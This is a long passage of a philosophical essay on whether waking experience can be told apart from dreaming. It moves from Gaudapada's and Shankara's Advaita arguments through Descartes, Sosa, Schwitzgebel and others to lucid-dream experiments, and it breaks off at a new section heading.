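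The woman could empty her glass before going to sleep and still dream that she was parched. The commentary in *Māṇḍūkya Upaniṣad* (Aruna 2018) describes a sleeper who has eaten and drunk his fill, then dreams that he has had no food or drink for days. The water the woman drank while awake doesn't relieve her thirst in the dream. On another night, she drinks from the dreamed well and wakes up thirsty. Advaita Vision's *Waking Vs Dream* concludes that dream water is useful to a dreamer and waking water is not.

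This does answer anyone who thinks that whatever is useful must be real, because the dreamed water is useful to her while she dreams. But the two nights differ in two ways. When she wakes from the dream of thirst she is not thirsty, because the water she drank at bedtime is still in her, while nothing remains of the water from the well. And in the dream of thirst she has only forgotten the glass, whereas on waking from the other dream she remembers the well and judges that there was none. Gaudapada doesn't rely on this reply alone, since he ends the verse by returning to the point that things in both states begin and end. He repeats the pair of verses in his last chapter, as 4.31 and 4.32.

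The commentator reads verse 8 as a reply to an objection about the strange things people see in dreams but never when awake. A man may dream, for example, that he has eight arms and is riding an elephant with four tusks. The opponent argues that such things are unlike ordinary illusions and must be real in their own right, in which case dreams cannot serve as an example of unreality. Gaudapada answers that the oddities belong to the dreamer's condition, as the god Indra's thousand eyes belong to life in heaven. The commentator adds that whatever depends in this way on the perceiver's state is unreal, like the snake someone sees in a rope.

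Gaudapada also compares the dreamer to a traveller who knows the road to another country and sees what is there. The comparison fits poorly, because the things a traveller sees abroad are real, but Gaudapada needs it only to explain why dreamers are not surprised by the strange things they see. A gloss in Wisdom Library's *Kārikā, verse 2.8* makes that point more directly: even grotesque things in a dream seem perfectly normal to the dreamer.

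Gaudapada's strongest argument, in verses 9 and 10, concerns outwardness. People who are awake distinguish a cup they imagine from a cup on the table, and dreamers make the same kind of distinction. In her dream, the woman at the well might wish for a cup and picture one. She would regard the cup as imaginary and the well as real, and she would be wrong about the well. So making this distinction does not guarantee that the things a person considers real are real. Like Vasubandhu's dream cases, though, this shows only that waking people could be mistaken, not that they are.

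In verse 11, an opponent asks who perceives these unreal objects and who imagines them. If nobody does, Gaudapada has abolished the self along with the world. He replies in verse 12 that the Self imagines them in itself, by its own *maya* (its power to produce appearances), and that the Self alone perceives them. The commentator sees this as the point where Advaita differs from the Buddhists, because the Self supports knowledge and memory. A gloss in Nikhilananda adds that nobody can deny the Self, since the person who denies it takes the Self's place.

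That is a fair point against someone who says "there is no thinker", but it doesn't show that the thinker is unchanging, or that the same one is at work in every person and every state. Gaudapada calls his answer the settled conclusion of Vedanta. He set out to argue by reason, but he falls back on scripture when he introduces his own positive doctrine.

The last objection, in verse 14, is that imagined and external things differ in duration. An imagined thing lasts only as long as the thought of it, whereas an external thing connects two points in time, and other people can come back to it. The glass, for example, was beside the bed when the woman fell asleep and is there when she wakes. The commentator's example is a man who stays until the cow is milked, so that the stay and the milking each measure the other's length.

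Gaudapada says that this kind of duration is imagined too, and the commentator thinks the dream example fits it well. It does up to a point, since the woman may dream that the well has stood in her village for a century and that she drank from it as a child. An apparent past therefore does not prove a real one. But someone who checks the glass twice relies on more than its apparent age, and Gaudapada says nothing here about what such checks are worth. He gives a similar reply about vividness in verse 15, saying that inner things are faint and outer things distinct only because people perceive them through different organs, and that the same contrast occurs in dreams.

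### Shankara against the same kind of inference

Shankara certainly wrote the commentary under his name on the Brahma Sutra, a collection of very short aphorisms that systematise the Upanishads. According to aphorism 2.2.29, waking ideas are not like those in a dream, because they differ in nature. In his remarks, found in *Vedanta Sutras*, Shankara uses this against Buddhists who argue that people awake could see a post when none is there, as they do in dreams, since waking and dream experiences are equally ideas.

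He replies that waking shows dreams to be false. A man wakes and realises that he never met the great man he dreamed of meeting, and that his mind was dull with sleep. But the things people see when awake, such as posts, are "never negated in any state". He adds that dreams are a kind of memory, whereas waking perception is direct. A father who remembers his absent son does not see him, though he would like to, and everyone knows this difference from experience.

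Shankara then attacks the form of the inference. He says the Buddhists can find nothing wrong with waking ideas themselves, so they point to a feature that waking ideas share with dreams. Fire shares features with water, but those features can't prove that fire is cold, because people feel that it is hot.

All this seems to count equally against the inference at *Karika* 2.4, since "being perceived" is a shared feature, just like "being an idea". On verse 7 the commentator also said that dreams do contradict waking food and drink, which is hard to reconcile with "never negated in any state". Advaitins have noticed this conflict. On a mailing list, br_vinayaka (2007), in *AchArya on the Objects of the Waking State (B.S. II.2.29)*, quoted the phrase and asked whether dreams and deep sleep do in fact negate waking objects.

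The reply about fire and water is strong, but the claim about memory is weaker. The father knows that his son is away, while the woman at the well thinks the water is in front of her, so the difference that Shankara calls evident is evident only to someone awake. He could mean only that dreams are made of memories. Radpour reports that Shankara says something close to this in *A Thousand Teachings*, that dreams and memories both present what the mind has experienced while awake. But a dream could be made of memories without feeling like a memory, and then the dreamer would have no direct knowledge of the difference.

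### Can the two commentaries agree?

Advaitins usually answer that Shankara is speaking about different levels of reality. Later Advaitins distinguished three:

| Level | Sanskrit name | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ultimate | *paramarthika* | Brahman |
| Conventional | *vyavaharika* | The glass beside the bed |
| Illusory | *pratibhasika* | The dreamed well, or the snake seen in a rope |

Ordinary waking is enough to cancel the well, but only knowledge of Brahman cancels the glass. Reidy (2007), in *AchArya on the Objects of the Waking State (B.S., II.2.29)*, compares the levels to Russian dolls. Shankara defends the distinction between the glass and the well against the Buddhists, and in the *Karika* commentary he places both below Brahman. This also explains the phrase "never negated in any state". The states are waking, dreaming and dreamless sleep. Advaitins do not count the fourth as a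 state, so knowledge of Brahman can still negate the glass.

Negating the world does not make it vanish. Barua cites Shankara's remark that if knowledge of Brahman melted the world as fire melts butter, the first person to gain liberation would already have melted it.

Some Advaitins gave up the middle level. Prakashananda, who wrote around 1600, recognised only ultimate reality and reality that depends on a mind, and said that earlier teachers had spoken of a third kind as a concession to the ignorant. An objector asked him why people wake up in the room where they fell asleep. He answered that illusions can resemble one another, as when ten men run from one imaginary snake and each sees it for himself. His view again gives the glass the same status as the well, as in *Karika* 2.5, but it abandons the distinction that Shankara defended against the Buddhists. Barua places Shankara nearer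 to the Advaitins who allow the world some measure of reality.

A writer at Advaita Vision suspects that people appeal to the levels too quickly and so avoid examining Shankara's actual arguments, including his denial that objects could appear if there were no real ones. The suspicion has some merit. The levels make Shankara's two conclusions compatible, but they do not make the inference at verse 4 work. If an Advaitin offers it at the conventional level, where people debate, the glass and the well differ by Shankara's own account, and the reply about fire and water applies. At the ultimate level, there are no perceived objects to argue about and no one to convince.

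Another explanation is that Shankara faced different opponents, and that the two inferences only look alike.

| | Buddhist inference | Inference at *Karika* 2.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Waking cognition | Waking objects |
| Property to be proved | Has no external object | Illusory |
| Reason | It is a cognition | People perceive them |
| Example | Dream cognition | Dreamed objects |

If "illusory" means only "less than ultimately real", the glass can be illusory and still be outside the woman's mind. Shankara could then consistently reject the Buddhist conclusion and accept the Advaita one. But by verse 15 the commentator has concluded that the mind imagines waking objects as much as it imagines dreamed ones, which is very close to what the Buddhists said.

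Dalal (2022), in *Śaṅkara's philosophy of dreaming*, asks whether Shankara thinks that each person constructs the waking world, as a dreamer constructs a dream, or that God does. Dalal concludes that for Shankara a person's mind shapes how that person knows the waking world but does not create it as a deity would, although the distinction between person and God loses its meaning from the standpoint of Brahman. On this reading the dream is a loose illustration, because a dreamed well depends on the woman who dreams of it, while a glass in the waking world depends on consciousness but not on her.

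Shankara may not have written the *Karika* commentary. Darling's *Gauḍapāda, Shankara and Buddhism* describes it as "said to be written by" him, while the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats it as his. The commentary's promise to prove by reasoning alone that duality is unreal fits poorly with Shankara's view that independent reasoning cannot prove nonduality. If someone else wrote it, Shankara has no inconsistency to explain, but an Advaitin who accepts both the commentary and Shankara's view still does.

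Shankara still uses dreams as an illustration. In a passage that Radpour quotes from *A Thousand Teachings*, he says that a dream seems true until the dreamer wakes, and that in the same way people identify themselves with their bodies and trust their senses until they know the Self. The dream illustrates how a lasting error could end. He doesn't use the fact that people perceive things while awake to infer that waking is an error. A person can accept the illustration and reject the inference, and that may be the simplest way to make Shankara consistent.

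### Ram-Prasad's reading

Ram-Prasad (2002), in *Śaṅkara, dreaming and non-realism*, finds a more modest use for dreams. He starts from Shankara's reply to the Buddhists that people must assume a world outside themselves to explain why experience is as it is and to have any ordinary knowledge. Dreams show that people can experience a world that is not there. So although people need the assumption, nothing in their experience can prove that the world they experience is the one determinate reality.

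Ram-Prasad calls this position "non-realism". In a phrase that Barua quotes, Shankara is "[a]n anti-idealist about the denial of externality" and equally an anti-realist about its assertion. The woman should go on treating the glass as outside her and reject the Buddhist's claim that it isn't, but she cannot step outside all her experience to check. Ram-Prasad presents this as a reconstruction that draws a good deal on later Advaitins, including the twelfth-century sceptic Shri Harsha, who held that people's cognition of the regularities they observe is enough to explain those regularities.

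This argument assumes less about dreams than any other Advaita argument that uses them. It doesn't need the rule that everything perceived is unreal, and it respects the differences between waking and dreaming that Shankara insisted on. But it also proves much less than Gaudapada wanted, because the world may be independent even if nobody can prove that it is. Ram-Prasad thinks the argument leaves Brahman possible, but he doesn't expect the further case for Brahman to persuade people who don't already believe in Brahman or a God. Verse 4 of the *Karika* is also hard to read this way, since Gaudapada says there that waking objects *are* unreal.

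### Vedantins who think dreamed things are real

Ramanuja agrees with Shankara about the Buddhists. Commenting on the same aphorism (number 28 in his text) in *Vedanta Sutras*, he says that dreams come from organs impaired by drowsiness and that waking cognitions sublate them. He adds a dilemma that resembles one of Kumarila's. If no cognition has real content, the cognition the Buddhist gets from his own inference has none and proves nothing. If that cognition does have real content, all the others must have it too, since they are equally cognitions. The second half works very well as a parody of the Buddhist's way of generalising from dreams, but it would be a bad argument if Ramanuja offered it as his own, because one true belief does not make every belief true.

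Elsewhere, though, Ramanuja holds that God creates the things people dream of. He relies on the same passage of the Brihadaranyaka that Gaudapada used in verse 3. According to that passage, there are no chariots in the dream state, but "he creates" chariots, horses and roads. Ramanuja takes "he" to be God, because a soul in bondage has no power to create such things. The Brahma Sutra calls dreams *maya*, which he interprets as "wonderful", not "illusory".

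He also argues from prophecy. Radpour quotes his claim that dreams foretell good and bad fortune, which they could not do if they depended on the dreamer's own wishes. Shankara accepted that dreams can be prophetic but drew a different conclusion. In *The Vedanta Sutras of Badarayana* he allows that a dream can be a sign of what is coming even if the things seen in it, such as chariots, are illusions.

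Madhva's theory, that God makes dreams out of impressions stored in the mind, undermines Gaudapada's argument more directly. In the passage Radpour quotes, Madhva says that dreamed things have no perceptible dimensions and so can only be made of impressions. If a dreamed elephant takes up no space, it doesn't matter that the body has no room for one, and Gaudapada's first verse fails. His second verse also fails, because a dreamer doesn't have to travel for a month to reach impressions in his own mind.

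Few people today would accept either theory as it stands, but Madhva's has a simple secular version. The woman really had a dream, and the image of the well was real, but her belief that it was a well was false. Ramanuja's position is harder to make consistent. If God made the well, it is odd for Ramanuja to argue against the Buddhists that waking sublates it. Perhaps waking cancels only her belief that the well belonged to the waking world, or perhaps he was granting the Buddhists their view of dreams for the sake of argument.

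Either theory leaves the inference at verse 4 without an example that both sides accept. The commentator could use the mirage or the snake in the rope instead, but he would again have to show that these are unreal because people perceive them. Or he could use verse 6 to argue that even a chariot made by God begins and ends within the night, and so is not real in the strict sense. Ramanuja would reject that sense of "real", and the argument would no longer need dreams, since the water in the glass begins and ends too.

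## Whether a person can tell from inside that they are awake

Vasubandhu and Gaudapada both noticed that dreamers usually take what they see to be real, and from this drew conclusions about the objects people see when awake. Descartes started from the same fact in the first of his *Meditations* (1641), but drew a conclusion only about what he knew.

The worry is much older than Descartes. In Plato's *Theaetetus* (158b–d), a dialogue about what knowledge is, Socrates asks what proof anyone could give that he is awake and not dreaming the present conversation. Theaetetus cannot think of any, because people could dream the same conversation. Socrates adds that people spend as long asleep as awake, and are equally sure of their beliefs in both states. According to *Dreaming, Philosophical Issues*, if Theaetetus cannot tell whether he is dreaming, he cannot trust his senses about the world around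 him.

The Chinese philosopher Zhuangzi, who lived in the fourth century BCE, dreamed that he was a butterfly. Afterwards he wondered whether he was a man who had dreamed of being a butterfly or a butterfly now dreaming of being a man (as retold in Hamdo, 2025, *Imagination and belief in dreams*).

### Descartes's doubt

Descartes wanted to set aside every belief he could find a reason to doubt. He began with ordinary mistakes of the senses, such as misjudging the size of something, but a closer look usually corrects these. So he chose a case he could hardly examine more closely. He was sitting by the fire in his dressing gown, holding a piece of paper. He shook his head and stretched out his hand on purpose, and everything seemed too distinct for a dream. Then he remembered that similar thoughts had deceived him before, when he was really "lying undressed in bed".

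His reasoning runs like this:

1. I have had dreams in which I was convinced that I was awake and perceiving ordinary things, such as a fire.
2. Everything in my present experience could also occur in a dream like that.
3. So nothing in my present experience is a sure sign that I am awake.
4. I know through my senses that there is a fire in front of me only if I can rule out that I am dreaming.
5. Without a sure sign that I am awake, I cannot rule that out.
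6. So I do not know through my senses that there is a fire in front of me.

The philosopher Jim Stone reconstructs the argument with a weaker conclusion, "I cannot be certain that I am not dreaming now". Anyone who thinks that people can know things without being certain of them can accept this conclusion and still claim to know that they are awake.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dreams and Dreaming* (2015) calls this the Now Dreaming Doubt and distinguishes it from the Always Dreaming Doubt, the possibility that Descartes has never been awake. Dreams give much less support to the second doubt, because Descartes's evidence that dreams had deceived him was that he woke up and found himself in bed, and he cannot use that evidence if he doubts that he has ever woken up. Neither doubt affects beliefs that do not come from the senses. Descartes thought he could know even in a dream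 that two and three make five, and to doubt that he had to imagine an all-powerful deceiver.

The conclusion is about what Descartes can know, and it leaves open whether there is a fire. He may be awake beside a real one and unable to prove it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Dreaming* describes him as "left unsure that the objects in front of him are real".

To conclude that the fire is unreal, he would need another premise, such as that nothing exists unless somebody can know it exists. On one reading, Vasubandhu relied on a similar principle. But Descartes's doubt also leaves him unable to know that there is *no* fire, so it gives him no reason to prefer that answer. He could instead assume that if people cannot tell two experiences apart, the objects of both are equally real, which would make waking fires as unreal as dreamed ones. But this premise is false of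 most things. A shopkeeper who cannot tell a forged banknote from a genuine one may still have a genuine one in the till.

Historians have sometimes claimed that Descartes's dreams led first to scepticism and then to Berkeley's idealism. In *Dreams, Scepticism and Idealism*, Frankel traces this claim to Andrew Baxter, one of Berkeley's earliest critics, and finds that Berkeley was "dismissive at best" about dream scepticism.

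### The asymmetry reply

Bernard Williams answered Descartes in an appendix to his book *Descartes* (1978). As Soteriou (2017) explains in *Dreams, agency, and judgement*, Williams pointed out that being able to tell whether something is so seems to involve two abilities, telling that it is so when it is and telling that it is not so when it isn't. People can have one without the other, since the living can easily tell that they are alive even though the dead cannot tell that they are dead.

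Williams listed several reasons why someone might be unable to tell what condition she is in, starting with the most drastic:

| Why she cannot tell | Example |
|---|---|
| She does not exist | Death |
| She cannot consciously do anything | Dreamless sleep |
| She cannot reach any conclusions | Some drugged states |
| She cannot reach rational conclusions | Severe drunkenness |

He thought dreaming belonged with drugged and drunken states. A dreamer, unlike someone in dreamless sleep, may have false beliefs. This would explain why people worry that they might be dreaming but not that they might be in dreamless sleep.

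If Williams is right, the thirsty woman's failure at the well does not show that she will fail beside the glass. In *Cartesian Epistemology without Cartesian Dreams?*, Ichikawa makes the same point against the philosopher Jennifer Windt, who had argued that if some dreams convince me that I am awake, I can never be sure that I am awake. Ichikawa replies that people can easily tell when they are completely sober, even though they sometimes cannot tell when they have had too much to drink.

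Williams can therefore accept that Descartes's dreams deceived him and still reject step 5. Descartes may be able to tell that he is awake because his mind is working properly, without needing a sign in his experience, just as a sober man can usually tell that he is sober without checking a list of symptoms.

A sceptic will answer that this assumes one already knows whether one is awake or dreaming. People who are awake may be able to tell that they are, but that helps the woman only if she is awake, which is what she wanted to find out. At the well, she could have gone through Williams's argument and found it just as comforting.

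Ichikawa would reply that she needs the ability to tell, but not a proof that she has it. Many contemporary philosophers take this view of perception in general. They think someone can know by looking that it is raining, even though she cannot show that her eyes are reliable without relying on her senses at some point. The same is true of logic, since any proof that a basic rule of inference is sound has to use that rule or another like it. A sceptic who rejects everything that people cannot prove independently will therefore have to give up perception and logic as well as the belief about the fire.

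This reply seems right. Descartes's argument was supposed to apply to everyone, awake or asleep, and it fails if people who are awake can tell that they are. But the woman can conclude from the reply only that if she is awake, she may well know it, and she cannot use it to find out whether she is awake.

### What waking adds to the power to judge

On Soteriou's account, judging and deciding are actions, and people lose the power to perform them when they sleep. A dreamer can still imagine that she is judging or deciding, but imagining an action is different from performing it, even if she does not realise that she is only imagining.

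This would also explain why dreamers do not notice the loss. People know a good deal about their own minds because they are directing them. Someone who deliberately pictures a beach knows that she is picturing one because she is doing it. A dreamer who cannot direct her thoughts lacks this knowledge, so she cannot tell that she is merely imagining or that she has lost control of her thoughts. Soteriou borrows the philosopher Brian O'Shaughnessy's idea that a dream is a kind of counterfeit waking, which the dreamer recognises as counterfeit only when she really wakes.

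Soteriou uses the account to answer the charge that it is arbitrary to assume one is awake. The woman cannot step back and question whether she can direct her own thinking without directing it. Descartes similarly said that the mind uses its own freedom when it withholds assent from doubtful things.

This is a good answer for anyone who really is stepping back and reflecting, but a dreamer may seem to herself to be doing the same. Soteriou replies that seeming to reflect does not involve the self-knowledge that comes with really reflecting, so the sceptic cannot treat the two cases as alike. They do differ if the account of dreaming is correct. But the woman would have to know that it is correct before this could reassure her, and Soteriou does not argue that it is, so the paper's conclusions remain conditional on the account.

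Some reports of dreams count against it. Carter and Cowan, in *Safety and Dream Scepticism in Sosa's Epistemology*, quote a dreamer who was standing on a mountain and noticed that the sun was almost directly overhead. It was autumn, so the dreamer worked out that the sun should be at about 45 degrees and a person's shadow as long as the person is tall. The shadow was only about 30 centimetres long, so the dreamer concluded that this was a dream.

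That looks very much like reasoning. Soteriou suggests that dreamers regain some power over their thoughts in lucid dreams, but this dreamer seems to have done most of the reasoning before the dream became lucid. Carter and Cowan argue that if the dreamer came to know by inference that it was a dream, the beliefs behind the inference must have been real beliefs too. They concede that someone could still insist the inference was only apparent.

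### Dreams without beliefs

Ernest Sosa, whose work Soteriou is developing, answers Descartes more directly. If a woman dreams that a lion is chasing her, it does not follow that a lion is chasing her while she dreams. Similarly, Sosa says, if she believes *in her dream* that she is awake, it does not follow that she believes it *while she dreams*. He thinks that dreaming is a kind of imagining, and that dreamers only imagine having beliefs.

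Norman Malcolm denied that dreams are experiences at all. Sosa accepts that dreamers consciously imagine things, but he holds that the experiences, beliefs and decisions in their dreams are all merely imagined. On his view, the woman at the well only imagined believing that there was water in front of her, so she made no mistake. If he is right about beliefs, Descartes's first premise is false, because a dreamer who has no beliefs is not convinced of anything.

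Sosa then compares "I am awake" with Descartes's "I think". Someone considering whether she is awake can believe that she is, believe that she isn't, or suspend judgement. If she really believes that she is awake, she is right, because she could not have that belief while dreaming. She has no such guarantee with the other two options. Hamdo reports Sosa's conclusion that we can affirm "I think, therefore I am awake" just as well as "I think, therefore I am".

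The model has some independent support. Sosa observes that people are not at all responsible for what they do in their dreams, which would be odd if they had really decided to do it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also reports Ichikawa's 2009 argument that dreamed beliefs do not behave as beliefs normally do. They do not respond to what the dreamer perceives or lead her to act, and she picks them up and drops them without revising anything.

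In earlier work, Ichikawa objected that if dreamed beliefs are not real, someone who mistakes one for a real belief is deceived about her own mind. A dreamer may seem to herself to believe that she is awake, but she has no such belief, and she cannot tell this from really believing it. Sosa accepts that his model widens the doubt in this way, since Descartes would now have to ask whether he even *thinks* he sees a fire.

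Ichikawa has since become more sympathetic to Sosa. Sosa's evidence that he is awake is his belief itself, not just his impression of having one. A critic who counts only the impression as evidence assumes that people's evidence is limited to how things feel to them. Ichikawa rejects that assumption, as do most philosophers who think that perception can give knowledge without proof that it is reliable.

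Soteriou argues that even if Sosa is right about dreams, the guarantee works only for someone who can tell by reflection that he is right, and this is far from obvious. Unlike "I think", "I am awake" would depend on a disputed theory about sleep. Soteriou adds that if dreamers had no beliefs at all, even about what they were dreaming, they would be no more deceived than people in dreamless sleep. It would then be hard to explain why dreams have worried philosophers and dreamless sleep has not.

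Sosa does not rely entirely on the model. As Carter and Cowan explain, he thinks that if dreamers do have false beliefs, the possibility of dreaming is "too close for comfort", because people fall asleep and dream all the time. Many philosophers hold that a belief counts as knowledge only if it could not easily have been false. By that standard, a drowsy person who sees a computer in front of her might not know it is there, since she could easily have been asleep and dreaming of one. Sosa finds this absurd and gives up the standard. He holds that she knows the computer is there if her belief is true because she used her eyesight competently, even if she could easily have been asleep.

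### Hamdo on immersion

Hamdo argues that it makes little difference whether dreamers have beliefs. Someone who deliberately imagines going to check her mailbox knows that she is imagining, and she can stop when she likes. If she dreams the same thing, she feels the ground under her feet, hears the mailbox open and sees the envelopes, and she cannot tell from the experience that it is imaginary. She does not choose the images, and she is immersed in them. In Hamdo's view, this is enough to give her the feeling of believing, even if she forms no belief. If so, Sosa's answer does not solve Descartes's problem, because the dream can mislead her about what is happening without making her believe anything false.

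Hamdo compares dreaming to the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two equal lines look unequal even to people who have measured them. The comparison is not entirely helpful, because those people are not deceived. If the dreamer has no beliefs, it is unclear what the dream has deceived her about.

The argument is stronger when applied to the woman after she wakes. She certainly has beliefs then, and she may be tempted to trust them because they feel convincing. If a dream can produce the same feeling without any belief, the feeling is poor evidence that she is awake. Ichikawa could agree but reply that seeing the glass gives her better evidence. The main disagreement is therefore about whether her evidence can include seeing the glass, or only seeming to see it.

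### Gregory's test

People have proposed many practical tests for dreaming. The philosopher John Locke invited anyone who thought he might be dreaming to put his hand into a glass furnace. Gregory (2023), in *Imagining a Way Out of Dream Skepticism*, suggests another test, which depends on the view that the sights and sounds in dreams are mental images.

Gregory holds that nobody can have two images in the same sense at the same time. A person can see her office while visually imagining a forest, but she cannot visually imagine both at once. So the woman can test whether she is dreaming the glass by looking at it and trying to picture a forest. If she can do this while the glass stays in view, the glass is not an image, and she is not dreaming it.

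Gaudapada would have expected the test to fail. He claimed that dreamers also distinguish what they imagine from what they see, so the woman at the well could picture a cup while looking at the water. If Gregory is right, she could not do both at once. The well would fade while she pictured the cup, or the cup would become part of the scene. Researchers should be able to investigate this, at least with dreamers who can remember to try it.

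Even if Gregory is right about images, a dreamer might get the result wrong. The well could disappear for a moment and come back without her noticing, since dreamers overlook much stranger things. She might also dream that she had carried out the test successfully. Critics of Descartes's test, checking whether an experience fits with the rest of one's life, made the same complaint. A person who is awake can still learn something from Gregory's test if she carries it out properly, but she has to trust that she has. The test also shows nothing if dreams are more like hallucinations than mental images, as many dream researchers believe.

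### How likely is it that I am awake?

Suppose the woman has just asked herself whether she is awake and judged that she is. How confident should she be?

If that is all she has to go on, the answer depends on how often she makes this judgement while awake and how often she makes it in dreams. **The figures below are invented** and only show how the calculation works. Suppose that over several years she asks the question 100 times while awake and always answers correctly. In the same period she asks it *n* times in dreams, and on a share *e* of those occasions she wrongly answers that she is awake. She will then have judged herself awake 100 + (*n* × *e*) times in all, and been right 100 times. If she treats the present judgement as a random one from this collection,

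probability that she is awake = 100 ÷ (100 + *n* × *e*).

If she asks ten times in dreams and gets it wrong half the time, she makes five mistaken judgements. The probability that she is awake is 100 ÷ 105, or about 95.2%. The table gives the result for other invented figures.

| Times she asks in dreams | Wrong 10% of the time | Wrong 50% of the time | Wrong 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% | 99.5% | 99.1% |
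| 10 | 99.0% | 95.2% | 91.7% |
| 100 | 90.9% | 66.7% | 52.6% |

A person who asks herself whether she is awake can usually trust the answer "yes", even if she is very bad at answering in dreams, as long as she rarely asks there. If she asks only once in her dreams, she can be over 99% confident that she is awake, even with a 90% chance of getting it wrong in the dream. If she asks as often in dreams as she does awake and is nearly always wrong in dreams, her judgement is little more reliable than a coin toss. Socrates's remark to Theaetetus describes almost exactly this situation, in which people spend equal time dreaming and awake and are equally sure of themselves in each.

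In all nine cases, she answers correctly every time she is awake. So the asymmetry that Williams described can hold perfectly even if her judgement, taken by itself, may be weak evidence. Williams's defenders will say that she should consider it together with her clear head and full view of the room. Her circumstances matter too. Carter and Cowan contrast a professor about to give an inaugural lecture, full of caffeine and adrenaline, with a single father of two small children who works long shifts and hardly sleeps. The father should take the possibility of dreaming more seriously than the professor should.

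The calculation also helps to clarify the dispute between Sosa and his critics. If dreamers never make judgements, *n* is zero and she can be certain that she is awake, provided she is sure that she really made a judgement. If she knows only that she *seems* to have made one, she must count all the times she has seemed to make one in a dream, and she can no longer be certain.

Real figures would be hard to get. She would have to rely on memory, and people forget most of their dreams, so her count for dreams would probably be too low. If she doubts that she has ever been awake, she cannot use the method, because she has no reason to trust any of the counts.

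### Keeping a small credence

In *1% Skepticism*, Schwitzgebel (2014) is about 99.9% confident that he is awake, though he allows that the figure could reasonably be 99% or 99.99%. He asks how sure he can be that he would not have an experience like his present one in a dream.

A man sitting in his office can see the clutter on his desk, hear the freeway and feel the keys under his fingers. Everything is stable and fits with his memory of walking across campus after lunch. The words on the page don't change, a pinch hurts and the light switch works. He thinks dreams are usually sketchier than this, more like daydreams. But several respected researchers hold that dreams can be just as realistic as waking life, and he cannot be sure they are wrong.

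So he gives a 20% chance that he is mistaken about what dreams are generally like and, if he is, a 20% chance that he often dreams of ordinary office life. Together these give a 4% chance that such dreams are common for him. Even then, he would probably be awake for most experiences of this kind, so he multiplies by 5%. He then halves the result twice because he has doubts about how to assign credences in such cases and about scepticism itself. This leaves 0.05%, not far from the 0.1% he settles on.

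Schwitzgebel rightly doesn't take the exact figure seriously. He argues that a much lower figure, such as 0.001%, would require far more certainty about the nature of dreams than the evidence allows. In *Grounds for a Sliver of Skepticism* (2018), he compares the possibility that he is dreaming with the possibility that alien scientists removed his brain last night and are feeding it false experiences. He has no reason to think the aliens did this, but he has a reason to think he might be dreaming, because people dream every night and a serious theory implies that some dreams are like his current experience.

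A reader of that post objected that they hardly ever notice, while dreaming, how fragmentary and odd their dreams are. Perhaps our present experience is fragmentary too and we are failing to notice. If so, Schwitzgebel should put less weight on how detailed and stable his office seems, and his doubt should probably be somewhat larger.

Others have objected that the argument undermines itself. If Schwitzgebel is dreaming, his memories of what dreams are like may be part of the dream, and so he loses his evidence that he might be dreaming. He answers with the example of a person who knows the outside world only through video feeds. If she sees evidence on the feeds that they are unreliable, she should trust them less, rather than discard that evidence and go back to trusting them completely. This seems a good answer as long as the doubt stays small. It would not support someone who was nearly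 certain of being in a dream, because that person would have to trust the evidence a good deal.

A small doubt about being awake can occasionally affect what someone does. While working on the paper, Schwitzgebel was walking across an empty part of the campus to borrow books about dreaming when he jumped to see whether he could fly, and found that he could not. He put the chance that he was dreaming at about 0.3%. Flying would have been wonderful and failing would lose him only a little dignity, so by the values he assigns, jumping was slightly better than walking on.

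Schwitzgebel avoids the word "know" throughout the argument. In *Credence-First Skepticism* (2022) he explains that if scepticism is a claim about knowledge, much depends on what one thinks knowledge requires. Descartes was looking for beliefs free of all doubt, so even a 0.1% chance that he was dreaming would disqualify his belief that he was sitting by the fire. But people ordinarily say they know where their car is parked, despite a small chance that it has been stolen. By that standard, the woman can know that she is awake and that there is a glass beside her bed, and still admit that she might be dreaming.

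## What sleep experiments show about judging a dream while in it

The American philosopher Norman Malcolm argued in *Dreaming* (1959) that nobody who is sound asleep can judge anything, so Descartes's question could not come up during sleep. If so, Descartes never wrongly judged in his sleep that he was awake. Lucid dreams would also be impossible, because they require a sleeper to judge that she is dreaming.

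In *Reporting dream experience*, Windt (2013) traces this argument to a strict theory of meaning, on which a word's meaning depends wholly on the criteria people use to apply it. Malcolm held that the only criterion for saying that someone dreamed is that she wakes up and tells a dream, and that talking in her sleep shows only that she is partly awake. Like Sosa after him, he held that having a thought in a dream does not mean having it while asleep.

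Malcolm's main target was the new science of dreams. In 1953 Eugene Aserinsky and Nathaniel Kleitman woke sleepers during periods of rapid eye movement, now called REM sleep, and heard a detailed dream on 20 of 27 occasions. Researchers soon began to treat REM sleep as a sign of dreaming. Malcolm objected that they had changed the meaning of the word "dreaming".

His critics replied that scientists can justify a claim by how well a whole explanation fits the evidence, without a strict criterion for each word. Thomas Nagel added that even if the word "experience" does not apply to sleepers, something may still go on in their minds. By the 1960s the question seemed suited to laboratory study, but nobody yet had a way to get a report from a sleeper before she woke up.

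### Signals from sleeping dreamers

REM sleep paralyses most of the body but spares the muscles that move the eyes. Keith Hearne in 1978, and Stephen LaBerge and colleagues in 1981, therefore had dreamers signal with their eyes while asleep. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, the dreamer agrees before going to sleep on a pattern such as right-left-right-left, and makes it when she realises she is dreaming. Electrodes near her eyes record the movement while other electrodes show that she is in REM sleep. When she wakes, she confirms that she knew she was dreaming and gave the signal.

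*The new science of sleep* describes a later experiment in which lucid dreamers in a brain scanner signalled with their eyes that they were about to clench one hand in the dream and then the other. The researchers found that the dreamers' brain activity clearly matched that of people really clenching their hands.

The simplest explanation is that these people remembered an instruction, judged that they were dreaming and acted on the judgement. Malcolm could answer that anyone who signals is partly awake. If he defines "sound asleep" to exclude judging, no experiment could prove him wrong, but then Nagel's objection applies and the thesis is only about what that phrase means.

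His answer also has a scientific version. *The Persistent Paradox of Rapid Eye Movement Sleep (REMS)* argues that dreamers almost always show signs of arousal when they signal, so lucidity may be a conscious way of leaving sleep. This objection is serious because sleep researchers suspect that parts of the brain can be in different states at once.

The largest study of brain recordings from lucid dreams gives it only limited support. Eye movements contaminate these recordings, which was the main difficulty for Demirel, Gott and colleagues (2024) in *Electrophysiological correlates of lucid dreaming*. They therefore pooled data from five laboratories, covering 44 lucid dreams by 26 practised dreamers, and removed the contamination in several stages. ZME Science's *Scientists just found the clearest evidence yet* reports that lucid and ordinary REM sleep then looked much alike at the scalp,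 although estimates of activity deeper in the brain differed. Lucid dreams also showed less power than wakefulness across a wide range of frequencies. So the dreamers were not simply awake with their eyes shut, though their sleep was not quite the usual kind.

### Questions and answers during sleep

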